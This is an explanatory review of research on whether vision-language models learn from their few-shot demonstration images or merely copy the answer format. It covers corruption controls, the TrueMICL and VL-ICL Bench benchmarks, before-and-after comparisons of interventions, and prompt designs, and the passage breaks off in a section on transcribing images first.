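# Training and prompting methods that make vision-language models use demonstration images

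## What does it mean for a vision-language model to use its demonstration images?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. Like the text-only models it derives from, it can pick up a task from its prompt. A user puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, before the real question, and the model follows their pattern without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and count the demonstrations in "shots", so a 4-shot prompt contains four demonstrations.

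Each demonstration consists of an image, a question or instruction, and an answer. Models often imitate the text of the demonstrations and make little use of the images. Researchers have tried to change this by rewriting prompts, building new training data, training on preferences between answers, reweighting the model's attention, and injecting vectors into its internal state. Accuracy gains have been reported for most of these methods, but a gain alone is weak evidence that the model uses the images, because demonstrations can improve accuracy considerably even when the model ignores their images.

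### From images to tokens

A language model works on tokens, small pieces of text that it represents as vectors. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) describes the usual way of adding images. A visual encoder turns the image into features, a projector maps those features into the vector space of the word tokens, and the language model reads the resulting visual tokens alongside the text. An image can take up far more tokens than the answer shown with it, which may be a single number. According to *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Idefics3 uses 169 tokens for an image of 364 by 364 pixels, and Qwen2-VL can use up to 16,384 for one image.

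Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, every token gets a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (This "query" is unrelated to the user's final question.) The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. The last token of the prompt can therefore draw directly on an image four demonstrations back, but it can also draw almost entirely on the text. Because the weights sum to one, more weight on the text leaves less for the images.

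The prompt itself is a list of triples followed by an incomplete one:

(image₁, question₁, answer₁), …, (imageₙ, questionₙ, answerₙ), (query image, query question, ?)

One prompt that Chen and colleagues (2025) print in full begins with an instruction to learn from the demos and give only the answer. The first demonstration is an image, the question "What is the result of the following mathematical expression?" and the answer 12. Three more demonstrations have the same form. The prompt ends with the query image, the same question and the word "Answer:", and the model has to continue from there.

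### Format, task and rule

Suppose the four demonstrations are photographs with one-line captions. Even without the photographs, the captions show the answer format, which is one short, plain sentence, and the task, which is captioning. The model already knows how to caption from its training, so it needs only the query image to do the rest. Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of demonstrations on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, using CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions. Qwen2-VL scored 120.1 with no demonstrations, 119.9 with the text of four demonstrations, and 120.2 with both their text and images.

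Their clock puzzle, by contrast, requires the model to use the demonstration images. Each image shows a clock whose hands point to two numbers, and the answer is, for instance, the product of the two. Suppose the hands point to 3 and 4 in the first demonstration, with the answer 12, and to 2 and 5 in the second, with the answer 10. The query clock points to 6 and 7. From the text of the demonstrations alone, a model can learn only that the answer is a number. It needs the clocks as well as their answers to learn that the rule is multiplication, which gives 42, and not addition, which gives 13. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, got 2% of these puzzles right with no demonstrations and 87% with four, so at least one model of that generation could already learn such a rule from images.

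The vocabulary for this distinction comes from work on text-only models. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the general look of the inputs and the answers, then falls back on what it learned in training. Which answer belongs to which input makes no difference, so that, for inputs x and answers y,

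p(y | x_test, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

In task learning, the model works out a new mapping from the pairs, so it fails when the pairs are wrong. Pan and colleagues isolated task recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels. They isolated task learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removing every hint about the task from the prompt. Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with model size and the number of demonstrations, while accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that the two abilities compete during pre-training and that stronger competition is associated with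 worse in-context learning.

When these definitions are applied to images, recognition can draw on the pictures as well as the text. A row of bird photographs, for example, hints at a task about birds. But the questions and answers usually identify the task without the pictures. The model does need the demonstration images to learn a new rule linking images to answers, because only the pairing of images with answers shows that rule.

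A model's accuracy may improve with demonstrations because it copies the style, length or set of answers in their text. This is called format matching, and on ordinary question-answering benchmarks it can look just like learning. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenFlamingo, an open model from 2023, visual questions with demonstrations from either the same dataset or a different one. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations when they came from the same dataset, but barely or not at all when they came from the other one, even though the type of task was the same. Their scoring required an exact match, and they show a correct two-word answer that was marked wrong because the expected answer had one word. They suspect that models of this kind learn only formatting from such demonstrations.

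### The early evidence of neglect

In the first systematic test, *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023), Chen, Han and colleagues tested seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets and on COCO captioning. The models came from the OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS families, both open reproductions of DeepMind's Flamingo. The researchers either deleted the demonstration images or replaced them with plain white ones. Either way, the models kept most of their performance, and on some tasks the scores hardly changed. Deleting the query image instead lowered question-answering scores by up to 50% and captioning scores to nearly zero.

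Damaging the text had very different effects. Replacing the answers with random words reduced performance almost to zero, and swapping in unrelated questions also hurt it badly. Wrong answers did little harm as long as they were answers to the same question. Task recognition predicts this pattern, since a wrong answer can still show what kind of answer is expected. For example, if the demonstration asks how many books there are and the picture shows three, "5" still shows that the answer should be a number.

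The architecture was part of the cause. Flamingo-style models insert images through a masked cross-attention layer, in which each text token attends only to the most recent image before it. The tokens of the final question attend directly to the query image, but information from an earlier image reaches them only through the text of its own demonstration. When Chen and colleagues (2023) masked out the demonstration images, the model's last-layer hidden states stayed about 90% similar to the originals. Newer models mostly feed visual tokens straight into the prompt and don't have this bottleneck. But architecture cannot fully explain the behaviour, since Chen and colleagues also report similar behaviour in Qwen-VL, which lacks the masked layer.

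In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) tested more tasks, mainly with the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS, and found less uniform results. On visual question answering, removing the demonstration images or replacing them with random ones lowered scores by only 1.2 to 1.5 points at 16 shots. On image classification, where the text of a demonstration is a label of one or two words, the same changes lowered accuracy to about the level reached without demonstrations. In captioning, the demonstration captions alone raised the score by 31 points over no demonstrations, and adding the matching images raised it by another 20.

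That last figure seems inconsistent with the near-zero effect in the 2023 study. But deleting an image also breaks the alternation of image and text that such models were trained on. Dos Santos and colleagues found that Idefics2, before its instruction tuning, wrote much worse captions when they deleted the demonstration images, but its captions changed little when they blacked the images out. Baldassini and colleagues found that random, mismatched images pushed IDEFICS toward generic captions made of the most common words in the dataset. A model that ignored how images and captions were paired would not be expected to do this, so it is fair to call these models "text-driven" but an overstatement to call them "blind".

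Choosing better demonstrations did not obviously help the models learn either. A popular method retrieves the training examples most similar to the query. Baldassini and colleagues compared it with a vote that doesn't use the language model. Each retrieved example votes for its own answer, with a weight that grows exponentially with its similarity to the query. On classification, the model did no better than the vote. The vote fell short on captioning and question answering, but on these tasks the model sometimes copied the last demonstration's answer word for word. With retrieved examples, it did so in 12% of question-answering cases (leaving out yes/no answers). For captions, the rate was 24% at four shots and fell to 4% at 32. Such copying was extremely rare with randomly chosen demonstrations. In related work, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that retrieval by image similarity raised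 scores even when they removed the retrieved images afterward, because similar images had brought more relevant text with them.

All of this is history, about models several generations old. The question has outlived them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) still describes it as contested whether current models learn from demonstration images at all. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, gave the clock puzzle to Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model. It solved every puzzle when the clocks came as text, and also when it first transcribed the images itself and then answered, so neither its eyesight nor its in-context learning was at fault. From the images directly it scored 70.4% when the prompt asked the task's own question. That fell to 12.8% under a generic instruction, one that tells the model to look at the demonstrations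 and gives no hint of the rule. Claude Opus 5 reached 36.1% under the generic instruction. (GPT-4o's 87% is not comparable: it comes from four shots and the task's own question, while the other figures average over one, two and four shots.)

### How training can produce neglect

A model that can read a clock and still ignores it has probably learned to. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more probable, that is, to lower −log p(answer | everything in the prompt). Suppose the query image and the text already settle the answer, as they do in captioning and in most visual question answering. Then

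p(answer | query image, all text, demonstration images) = p(answer | query image, all text),

and a model that ignores the demonstration images can reach the same minimum loss as one that studies them. Gradient descent has nothing to push with. There may even be a price for looking: dos Santos and colleagues found that the LLaVA models they tested captioned better when they left the demonstration images out, and they suspect that the extra visual content was a distraction.

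Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to earlier datasets built specifically to improve multimodal in-context learning. Those datasets mostly recast captioning and general question answering as few-shot prompts. The model doesn't need any of the demonstrations in these prompts, so the training can teach it to ignore their images. Benchmarks of the same kind fail to expose the problem.

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) found a similar competition in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, where they trained two-layer transformers on synthetic classification problems whose data statistics they could set exactly. A network can lower its loss by memorising which class gets which label, or by finding a matching example in the context and copying its label. The networks learned to copy only when the data held so many varied classes that memorising became inefficient. With data from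 a single modality, making the network bigger shifted it back toward memorising. These are toy networks in which context competes with memory, whereas in a real few-shot prompt the demonstration images compete mostly with the text. The same logic still applies: a network learns to use a source of information when doing so lowers the loss more efficiently than the alternatives.

Shabtay and colleagues tested this directly on a full-sized model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They fine-tuned two versions on the same demonstrations and queries, one with the rule hidden and one with the rule stated in a sentence added to the prompt. The version trained with the rule stated gained less accuracy on new tasks and lost less when the demonstration answers were shuffled, so adding the rule had made the model rely less on its demonstrations.

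### Reading the query image versus learning from the demonstrations

A prompt contains both a query image and demonstration images, so a method can make a model more "visual" without improving its use of the demonstrations. The model may see more accurately what the question is about, rather than learn from the demonstration images what to do. Both improvements raise accuracy on many benchmarks, and the phrase "attends more to images" can describe either.

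In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) gave models the same problems in words and in pictures. Each problem presents a group of shapes with one odd item out, and the demonstrations determine whether to name its colour or its shape. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.4% in words and 63.6% in pictures; across four models the gap ranged from about 4 to 25 points. In some errors the model used the wrong rule, such as answering "star" when the demonstrations called for a colour. In others it had the right rule but misread the query picture. From the model's internals, Wang and Li conclude that its final layers are influenced more by what is visible in the query image than by the rule the model had formed from the demonstrations.

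Better visual perception would fix the misreadings without changing how the model uses demonstrations. Even the wrong-rule errors can be fixed without using the demonstration images. If every demonstration answer is a colour word, the model can infer from the text alone that the task is about colour. Its score on this task can therefore rise even if it uses only the demonstration answers and the query image.

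The clock puzzle can't be solved that way, as a control experiment by Shabtay and colleagues shows. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on single images with the rule spelled out in words and no demonstrations, then tested it on few-shot tasks under the generic instruction. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 88.7% on operator induction, where the model must infer which arithmetic operation joins two numbers, and from 63.9% to 80.3% on completing palindromic numbers. On the clock puzzle it fell from 12.8% to 11.0%. Training on the same query images with demonstrations and a hidden rule raised the clock score to 62.8%, but the operator induction score was 88.9%, almost the same as the control's. Operator induction alone could not have shown which model had learned to use its demonstrations, because both models gained about twelve points.

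## How can real use of the images be told apart from copying the answer format?

A model can become more accurate by copying the answer format of the demonstrations or by learning from their images. To tell the two apart, researchers corrupt one part of the prompt and measure how far accuracy falls. These tests work only on benchmarks whose tasks require the corrupted part.

### What each control isolates

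| Control | What the researcher changes | What a fall in accuracy reflects |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Removes every demonstration | The value of the demonstrations as a whole, text included |
| Text-only demonstrations | Deletes the demonstration images | The value of the images, plus any harm from the unfamiliar prompt layout |
| Blank images | Replaces each image with plain black or white | The value of what the images show |
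| Images shuffled | Moves the images to the wrong demonstrations | The value of the correct pairing |
| Answers shuffled | Moves the answers to the wrong demonstrations | The same, provided that every demonstration asks the same question |
| Different rule | Substitutes demonstrations of another rule | How far the model follows what the demonstrations show, through images or text |
| Generic instruction | Replaces the task's own question with neutral wording | The value of hints in the question |

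In the earlier clock example, one demonstration shows 3 and 4 with the answer 12, and the other shows 2 and 5 with the answer 10. Deleting or blanking the clocks leaves the two answers as a guide to the format. Swapping the clocks between the demonstrations keeps every picture and word in the prompt, but 3 and 4 now go with 10, so multiplication no longer fits. Because the swap doesn't change the text, any drop in performance has to come from the images.

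Blanking the demonstration images is a cleaner control than deleting them, because deletion also disrupts the prompt's layout. Besides Idefics2, dos Santos and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, a model trained on single image-caption pairs. One version of it wrote much worse captions without the demonstration images, but when they only blacked the images out, its scores improved on two of the three caption datasets.

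The result also depends on the task. In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS four randomly chosen demonstrations and corrupted the images in five ways: deleting them, blanking them, adding noise, substituting random images, or shuffling them. Accuracy hardly changed on medical questions and on pictures in unusual styles. When the task was to extract particular fields from text-heavy pictures, removing or replacing the images lowered accuracy, sometimes to well below the level without demonstrations. Adding noise had almost no effect even on this task, presumably because the model could still read the pictures, so noise of that strength is a poor control.

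When every demonstration asks the same question, shuffling the images is nearly the same as shuffling the answers, because both produce mismatched pairs. Shabtay and colleagues tested both shuffles on the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B with four demonstrations and a generic instruction, and accuracy fell by 30.5 and 30.9 points. They take the similarity as evidence that the rule lies in the pairing of images and answers, not in either alone. But the two losses should be similar for any model, so only their size is informative.

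Shuffling the answers and shuffling the images have different effects when the demonstrations ask different questions. If one demonstration asks for the colour of a bus and another for the number of dogs, shuffling the answers can pair the bus question with "three". That mismatch would confuse even a model that doesn't use the images. Shuffling the images is the safer control because it keeps each question with its own answer.

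In the same experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 66.6% over five tasks with intact demonstrations, about 36% with shuffled pairs, and 32.4% with no demonstrations. So roughly 31 of the 34.2 points gained from demonstrations required the correct pairing, and only 3 or 4 came from things that shuffling doesn't change, such as the format and range of the answers. Despite its poor score on clocks, the model clearly benefits from demonstration images on other tasks.

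Replacing the demonstrations with ones that follow a different rule tests whether the model follows what it sees. Suppose the two clocks above are given the answers 7 and 7, which fit addition. A model that learns from them will answer 13 for a query clock pointing to 6 and 7, and the scorer will mark this wrong because the expected answer is still 42. A low score therefore suggests that the model learned from the demonstrations, though not necessarily from their images. If the new answers are shape names instead of colours, for example, the model can pick up the change from the text.

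Using a generic instruction removes a hint from the question without changing the demonstrations. The usual clock prompt, for example, asks for the result of a mathematical expression, which already rules out most questions one could ask about a clock.

### TrueMICL

Chen and colleagues (2025) built the TrueMICL dataset, the source of the clock puzzle, to test for this difference. Its tasks must meet five conditions. A task must be unsolvable without the demonstration images, and the link between image and answer must be rare in training data. The images must be easy to read and the reasoning within the language model's ability, so that failure doesn't simply reflect poor perception or arithmetic. Finally, researchers must be able to generate more items and harder ones.

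The dataset has seven tasks. Each has 30 support items, which supply the demonstrations, and 100 test items, except character classification, which has 50 test items. The total is 860 items, although Chen and colleagues also give it as 867. The scorer requires an exact match for numbers and checks verbal answers for keywords. The table gives their results for Qwen2-VL, with four demonstrations in the last two columns.

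| Task | What the model has to supply | No demonstrations (%) | Text only (%) | Text and images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator induction | The result of a hidden operation on two numbers | 13.7 | 18.7 | 67.3 |
| Clock math | The same, for the numbers on a clock | 24.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| Outlier detection | A feature of the odd shape out, such as its colour | 41.3 | 46.3 | 86.7 |
| CLEVR count | The number of objects of a certain kind | 34.3 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
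| Sudoku | The missing digits | 88.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Palindrome | The digit that completes a palindromic number | 30.3 | 38.3 | 96.0 |
| Character classification | The new name given to a film character | 23.0 | 24.3 | 83.3 |
| Average | | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |

On average, the text of the demonstrations raises the score by 4.6 points, from 36.4% to 41.0%, and the images raise it by another 36.7 points, to 77.7%. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the text raises the score only from 78.6% to 78.7%, and the images raise it to 79.1%. A method that made Qwen2-VL use its demonstration images much more could therefore hardly raise its VQAv2 score, and a method that does raise it substantially is probably doing something else. The images also added only 1.7 points on GQA and 1.3 on A-OKVQA, the two other question-answering sets that Chen and colleagues tried.

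TrueMICL's average includes two tasks that are poor tests of Qwen2-VL's use of images. Sudoku fails the dataset's first condition, because the model solves 88% of the puzzles from the query alone. Chen and colleagues made a harder version, on which GPT-4o scored 0% without demonstrations and 91% with four. Shabtay and colleagues left the ordinary version out of their tests because every model had a perfect score. The clock task does require the images, but Qwen2-VL gains only 3.3 points from them.

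In the outlier detection example that Chen and colleagues print, the demonstration answers "Green" and "Black" show that the task is about colour, but not whether to name the colour of the odd shape or of the majority. A model choosing between the two colours at random would score about 50%, close to the 46.3% that Qwen2-VL reached with text alone.

Chen and colleagues also tested 20 people on the tasks. The participants generally failed without demonstrations and did better with them. The researchers give no scores and describe no trial in which people saw the text of the demonstrations without the images. The human results therefore support the claim that the tasks require demonstrations, but only the model results support the claim that they require demonstration images.

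### VL-ICL Bench

*VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024), an older benchmark that many of the later papers use, grew out of doubts about ordinary question answering and captioning. The paper first measured how much six models gained from demonstrations on two question-answering sets and on COCO captions. The gains almost vanished when a language model judged the outputs instead, accepting any answer with the right meaning and grading captions for quality. In VizWiz, for instance, some questions have no answer, and a model that says "I don't know" fails an exact match with "Unanswerable" until demonstrations teach it the preferred word. Judging by meaning is thus another way to remove format matching without changing the prompt.

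Their own benchmark has ten tasks. In four of them the model draws a picture from a text prompt, which is a different problem. The other six take images and produce text:

| Task | Test items | Does it need the demonstration images? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Open MiniImageNet | 200 | Yes, to learn which of two made-up names belongs to which kind of object |
| Fast Matching MiniImageNet | 400 | Yes, to learn what relation between two pictures a made-up word stands for |
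| Operator Induction | 60 | Yes, to learn which operation an unknown sign stands for |
| Interleaved Operator Induction | 60 | Yes, for the same reason, with each number in its own picture |
| CLEVR Count Induction | 200 | No, a sufficiently detailed question would do |
| TextOCR | 200 | No, for the same reason |

Zong and colleagues say that a model could do CLEVR Count and TextOCR without demonstrations if the prompt were detailed enough. Their standard TextOCR prompt is already that detailed, with an instruction to answer with the text inside the red box. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 48.5% on TextOCR without demonstrations and at most 51.7% with them. A CLEVR Count demonstration pairs an attribute, such as a colour, with a number, so its text alone suggests counting.

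Copying can raise scores even on tasks that need the images. In Fast Open MiniImageNet, a model has to use an invented name, such as "dax", for a kind of object. Every model scores zero without demonstrations because it cannot guess the name. With demonstrations, a model that ignores the images and repeats one of the two names at random will be right about half the time. IDEFICS-80B rose from 0% to 62.5%, and most of that rise could be copying. LLaVA-OneVision-72B reached 98.7%, which copying alone cannot explain. The matching task also has two possible answers, and the best scores of five of the 16 models were between 49.9% and 51.1%. Guessing would produce the same gain of about 50 points over their scores without demonstrations.

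A model can also learn some unfamiliar tasks from the demonstration text alone. Xu and colleagues tested tasks that contradict or rarely appear in training data, including yes/no questions with flipped answers and questions the picture cannot answer, for which the right reply is to admit uncertainty. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* argues that a model can learn to flip answers or to say "I don't know" without using any visual evidence. This is clearly true of "I don't know", because the phrase appears in the demonstration text. It is less clear for flipped answers, since a model may have to look at the picture to notice that "yes" is wrong. Shuffling the images would help show whether it does.

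### Comparing a model before and after an intervention

The controls so far describe one model. To judge a method that claims to improve the use of images, researchers need to run the same corruption on the model with and without the method. Let A₀ and A₁ be the accuracies before and after the intervention with intact demonstrations, and C₀ and C₁ the accuracies with corrupted ones. The gain is A₁ − A₀, and the part of it that survives corruption is C₁ − C₀. The part that vanishes is

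(A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀) = (A₁ − C₁) − (A₀ − C₀).

The right-hand side is the increase in the loss that corruption causes. When only the demonstration images are corrupted, this is the increase in image dependence. Two hypothetical methods that both raise accuracy from 50% to 70% show the possible outcomes.

| | Intact (%) | Images shuffled (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 40 | 10 |
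| After method A | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After method B | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Methods A and B both raise accuracy by 20 points, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. When the demonstration images are shuffled, Method A's gain disappears, which shows that it depended on the pairing of images with answers. Method B keeps its full gain. Its model may have learned the answer format, learned to read the query image better, or learned to expect multiplication because its training contained a lot of it. A real method will often fall between the two. If shuffling removed 10 of the 20 points, those 10 would depend on the images.

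To test whether a gain depends on the demonstration images, a researcher has to corrupt the images and leave the text unchanged. Removing the demonstrations altogether can show that the gain depends on them, but not that it depends on their images. Suppose method B taught the model to copy the format of the demonstration answers more faithfully. Without demonstrations, the model would have no format to copy, so the gain would vanish just as method A's does.

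The comparison also works for methods that don't train the model. The researcher runs the model with and without the new prompt or the change to the attention weights. If a method replaces the demonstrations with a vector computed from them, the prompt may have no demonstrations left to corrupt. The researcher can instead shuffle the images before extracting the vector and check whether the vector still works.

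### What can distort the comparison

Wrong pairs can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. With four demonstrations of a different rule, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 16.4%, half of what it scored with none. That 16-point drop measures harm done by the wrong demonstrations, not the loss of help from the right ones. In the invented example, a method that left the model at 70% intact and 30% shuffled would show a vanishing gain of 30 points out of a total gain of 20. This still points to heavier reliance on the demonstrations, but it overstates how much accuracy the images contributed. Blank images are less likely to mislead, so it helps to report results with them alongside the shuffled results.

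A model can score higher on a test of image dependence just because it perceives the images more accurately. Suppose a model always tries to learn from the demonstration clocks but misreads many of them. A sharper visual encoder would raise its accuracy much more with intact demonstrations than with shuffled ones, so the test would show greater image dependence. The model would be getting more from the images, but it would still be using them in the same way.

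Posing the same problem in words or stating the rule outright can help show whether a model's errors come from handling the images or from learning the rule. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. Each of its 38 tasks applies a hidden rule to a row of shapes, such as naming the second of five, and presents the shapes either as words or as a picture. With 16 demonstrations, six open models scored on average 20 points lower on the pictures. The researchers then took five tasks with large gaps, stated the rule, and gave two models only the query. GPT-5.4 scored 100% with words and 81% with pictures, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 97.6% and 45.4%. Because the models didn't have to learn the rule from demonstrations, these gaps must come from reading the picture or applying the rule to what it shows.

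One of the five tasks shows the reverse. GPT-5.4 had to move a row of seven shapes two places to the left. When it had to infer the rule from 16 demonstrations, it got 13% right in words and 19% in pictures. When Xue and colleagues stated the rule and kept the demonstrations, it got 100% right in words and 95% in pictures. It could see and move the shapes, but had failed to work out the rule in either form. Studies of an intervention can use the same check. If the intervention raises accuracy as much when the rule is stated as when it is hidden, better perception or execution is a more likely explanation than better inference of the rule.

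Many papers support their claims with attention maps, which show where the model puts its attention weight. Chen and colleagues (2025), for example, report that DARA, their attention-reweighting method, raised the share going to image tokens from 28% to 46.7%. This doesn't prove that the model uses the images, because the weight only scales the value vector that a token passes on. If that vector carries nothing relevant, or later layers discard it, a large weight changes little. *CausalPrune* (2026) makes a related argument about methods that keep the image tokens with the most attention and drop the rest. Tokens from the same picture are correlated, so an irrelevant token can look important alongside a relevant one. Selection by attention therefore keeps some tokens that have little effect and drops some that matter. The paper instead estimates how much masking a token would change the output,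 which is a corruption test on a very small scale.

A heatmap that misses the relevant object is also weak evidence that the model ignored it. *Where To Look?* (2026) traced cause and effect in the vision encoders of several models and found tokens that strongly changed the output but did not reliably lie on the object.

The test sets are small, so the measured accuracies are imprecise. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 items and an accuracy of 50%, that is 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. At 90% accuracy the standard error is 3 points, and for the 50 items of character classification it can reach 7 points. Chen and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, but this doesn't remove the error from having few test items, because every seed uses the same ones.

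Comparing two models on the same items reduces the noise somewhat, since only the items on which they disagree affect the difference. If the trained model gets 12 items right that the untrained one missed, and misses 7 that the untrained one got right, it gains 5 points with a standard error of about 4.3. A gain of that size on one TrueMICL task could easily be due to chance. The before-and-after test is even noisier because it combines four accuracies. If each had an independent standard error of 5 points, the result would have a standard error of 10.

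Averaging over all seven tasks reduces the standard error of each accuracy to 2 points or less. The 37-point gain from images for Qwen2-VL is far larger than that. The 5-point gain from text is closer to the standard error, but it is probably real, because text-only demonstrations also beat no demonstrations on all seven tasks for all three open models that Chen and colleagues tested. VL-ICL Bench's two operator tasks have only 60 test items each, so their standard errors are as high as 6.5 points.

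## Which ways of writing the prompt make the demonstration images matter?

A corruption test spoils part of an existing prompt. A researcher can also write a prompt whose text doesn't determine the answer, so the model can infer the rule only from the demonstration images. A prompt can't train a model to look at images, because it doesn't change the model's weights. But it can prevent the model from taking the easier approach of answering from the text alone, and it can reveal when a model has no other way to answer.

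### The same text with different images

Suppose a "?" between two numbers stands for either addition or multiplication. The demonstration's text is always "result: 6", and only its image changes.

| | Demonstration image | Demonstration text | Query image | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 ? 5 | result: 6 | 4 ? 3 | 7 |
| Prompt B | 2 ? 3 | result: 6 | 4 ? 3 | 12 |

For a model that ignores demonstration images, these are the same prompt. If it always answers 7, it gets A right and B wrong, and guessing at random doesn't help it. More generally, take m prompts that differ only in their demonstration images and have m different correct answers, a₁ to aₘ. Let p(a) be the probability that the model answers a. Because the model ignores the only thing that changes, p is the same for all m prompts, and its expected accuracy is

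(1/m) · [p(a₁) + p(a₂) + … + p(aₘ)] ≤ 1/m,

since the probabilities of different answers cannot sum to more than one. With two prompts the limit is 50%. The model may copy the answer format perfectly, read the query image without error and know all of arithmetic, and the limit stays where it is.

A score above the limit also puts a minimum on how much the images matter. Let p and q be the answer probabilities under prompts A and B, and s the average accuracy, so that 2s = p(7) + q(12). Since q(12) is at most 1 − q(7), it follows that

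p(7) − q(7) ≥ 2s − 1.

If the model scores 80%, switching the demonstration image must change the probability of "7" by at least 60 percentage points.

If "2 ? 3" always means multiplication in the test set, a model could associate that picture with multiplication and ignore the answer, 6. Including prompts in which "2 ? 3" comes with "result: 5", and therefore means addition, prevents this because the model has to combine the picture with the answer shown.

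For everyday prompting, the strict version has a drawback, because four demonstrations that all end in 6 encourage the model to answer 6 again. It is probably better to vary the answers within each prompt and keep the list of answers the same across the matched prompts. For example, one prompt could use "1 ? 5" and "3 ? 5", which give 6 and 8 by addition, and its match could use "2 ? 3" and "2 ? 4", which give 6 and 8 by multiplication.

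Xu et al. and Shabtay et al. came close to this design by keeping the text fixed and moving the images to the wrong demonstrations. With two demonstrations and a generic instruction, such a swap lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.5% to 37.7%, not far above the 32.2% it reached with no demonstrations. But a shuffled prompt usually contains no consistent rule, so accuracy can only fall. In a matched pair, each prompt has a consistent rule, and the model has to change from one correct answer to another.

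### What the question gives away

Most prompts are much looser than this, and the question reveals part of the rule. To measure the effect of this, Shabtay and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B two TrueMICL tasks in four forms. In the first, text replaces the images. In the second, the model describes the images in writing and then answers from its descriptions. The third and fourth present the images directly. The third keeps the question written for the task, which for operator induction asks for the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number. The fourth replaces that question with "Look at the demonstrations and answer the final query."

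| Form of the prompt | Clock math with 1 / 2 / 4 shots (%) | Operator induction with 1 / 2 / 4 shots (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in words | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 | 99.8 |
| Images transcribed first | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 | 99.8 |
| Images, task's own question | 56.3 / 69.7 / 85.3 | 77.3 / 82.3 / 98.7 | 78.3 |
| Images, generic instruction | 9.3 / 11.7 / 17.3 | 62.0 / 76.7 / 91.3 | 44.8 |

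Shabtay and colleagues interpret the average fall from 78.3% to 44.8% as heavy reliance on textual cues. But with four demonstrations, the generic instruction lowers the score by 7 points on operator induction and by 68 on clocks. An image of a clock suggests that the task is to tell the time, whereas two coloured numbers look like an arithmetic problem whatever the prompt asks. The model mostly worked out the arithmetic operation from the demonstrations.

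Some of the loss on clocks may come from ambiguity. A single clock labelled "12" fits many rules, and the task's own question rules most of them out. The version in words also reduces ambiguity, because a description that mentions only two numbers leaves out irrelevant details. But ambiguity should shrink with more demonstrations, and the model was still at 17.3% after four.

So the generic instruction makes the images more necessary, but it is less clear whether it also makes the model use them more, because results differ between models. Over 11 tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 69.8% with the tasks' own questions and 62.3% with the generic instruction. Averages were higher with the generic instruction for two other open models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (57.2%, up from 52.2%) and Granite-Vision-4.1-4B (37.7%, up from 21.6%).

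On the task with invented object names, using the task's own question instead of the generic instruction raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 9.2% to 51.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 60.3% to 72.1%. A model that repeated one of the two names at random would score about as well as LLaVA-OneVision, so the new wording may only have led it to answer with an invented name. Random repetition doesn't explain Qwen3-VL-8B's score. However, the shuffling tests used only the generic instruction, so they don't measure how much either model relied on the demonstration images when given the task's own question.

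The layout of the demonstrations also matters. Shabtay and colleagues presented them either as separate turns of a conversation or all in one message, each with and without the generic instruction. On five TrueMICL tasks, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B did about equally well in the two layouts with the instruction (59.0% and 60.5%). Without it, the score fell by 7 points in the conversation and 16 in the single message, where accuracy on completing palindromes fell from 71.7% to 11.0%. Changing the format clearly helps the model recognize a few-shot problem, but no format got it to learn the clock task from the demonstrations, and its score there stayed between 6.7% and 12.8% in all four.

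Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?*, found a similar benefit from instructions in older models. An instruction placed before the demonstrations helped more consistently than one placed after or inside them. They also found that the order of image and text within a demonstration mattered more than the order of the demonstrations. These findings are about accuracy. They don't show that the models used the demonstration images, because an introductory sentence that describes the task makes those images less necessary.

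### Transcribing the images first

Qwen3-VL-8B still missed about 15% of the clock puzzles when given four demonstrations and the task's own question, but it missed none when it transcribed the images first. Its difficulty was reading the clocks and inferring the rule in a single pass.

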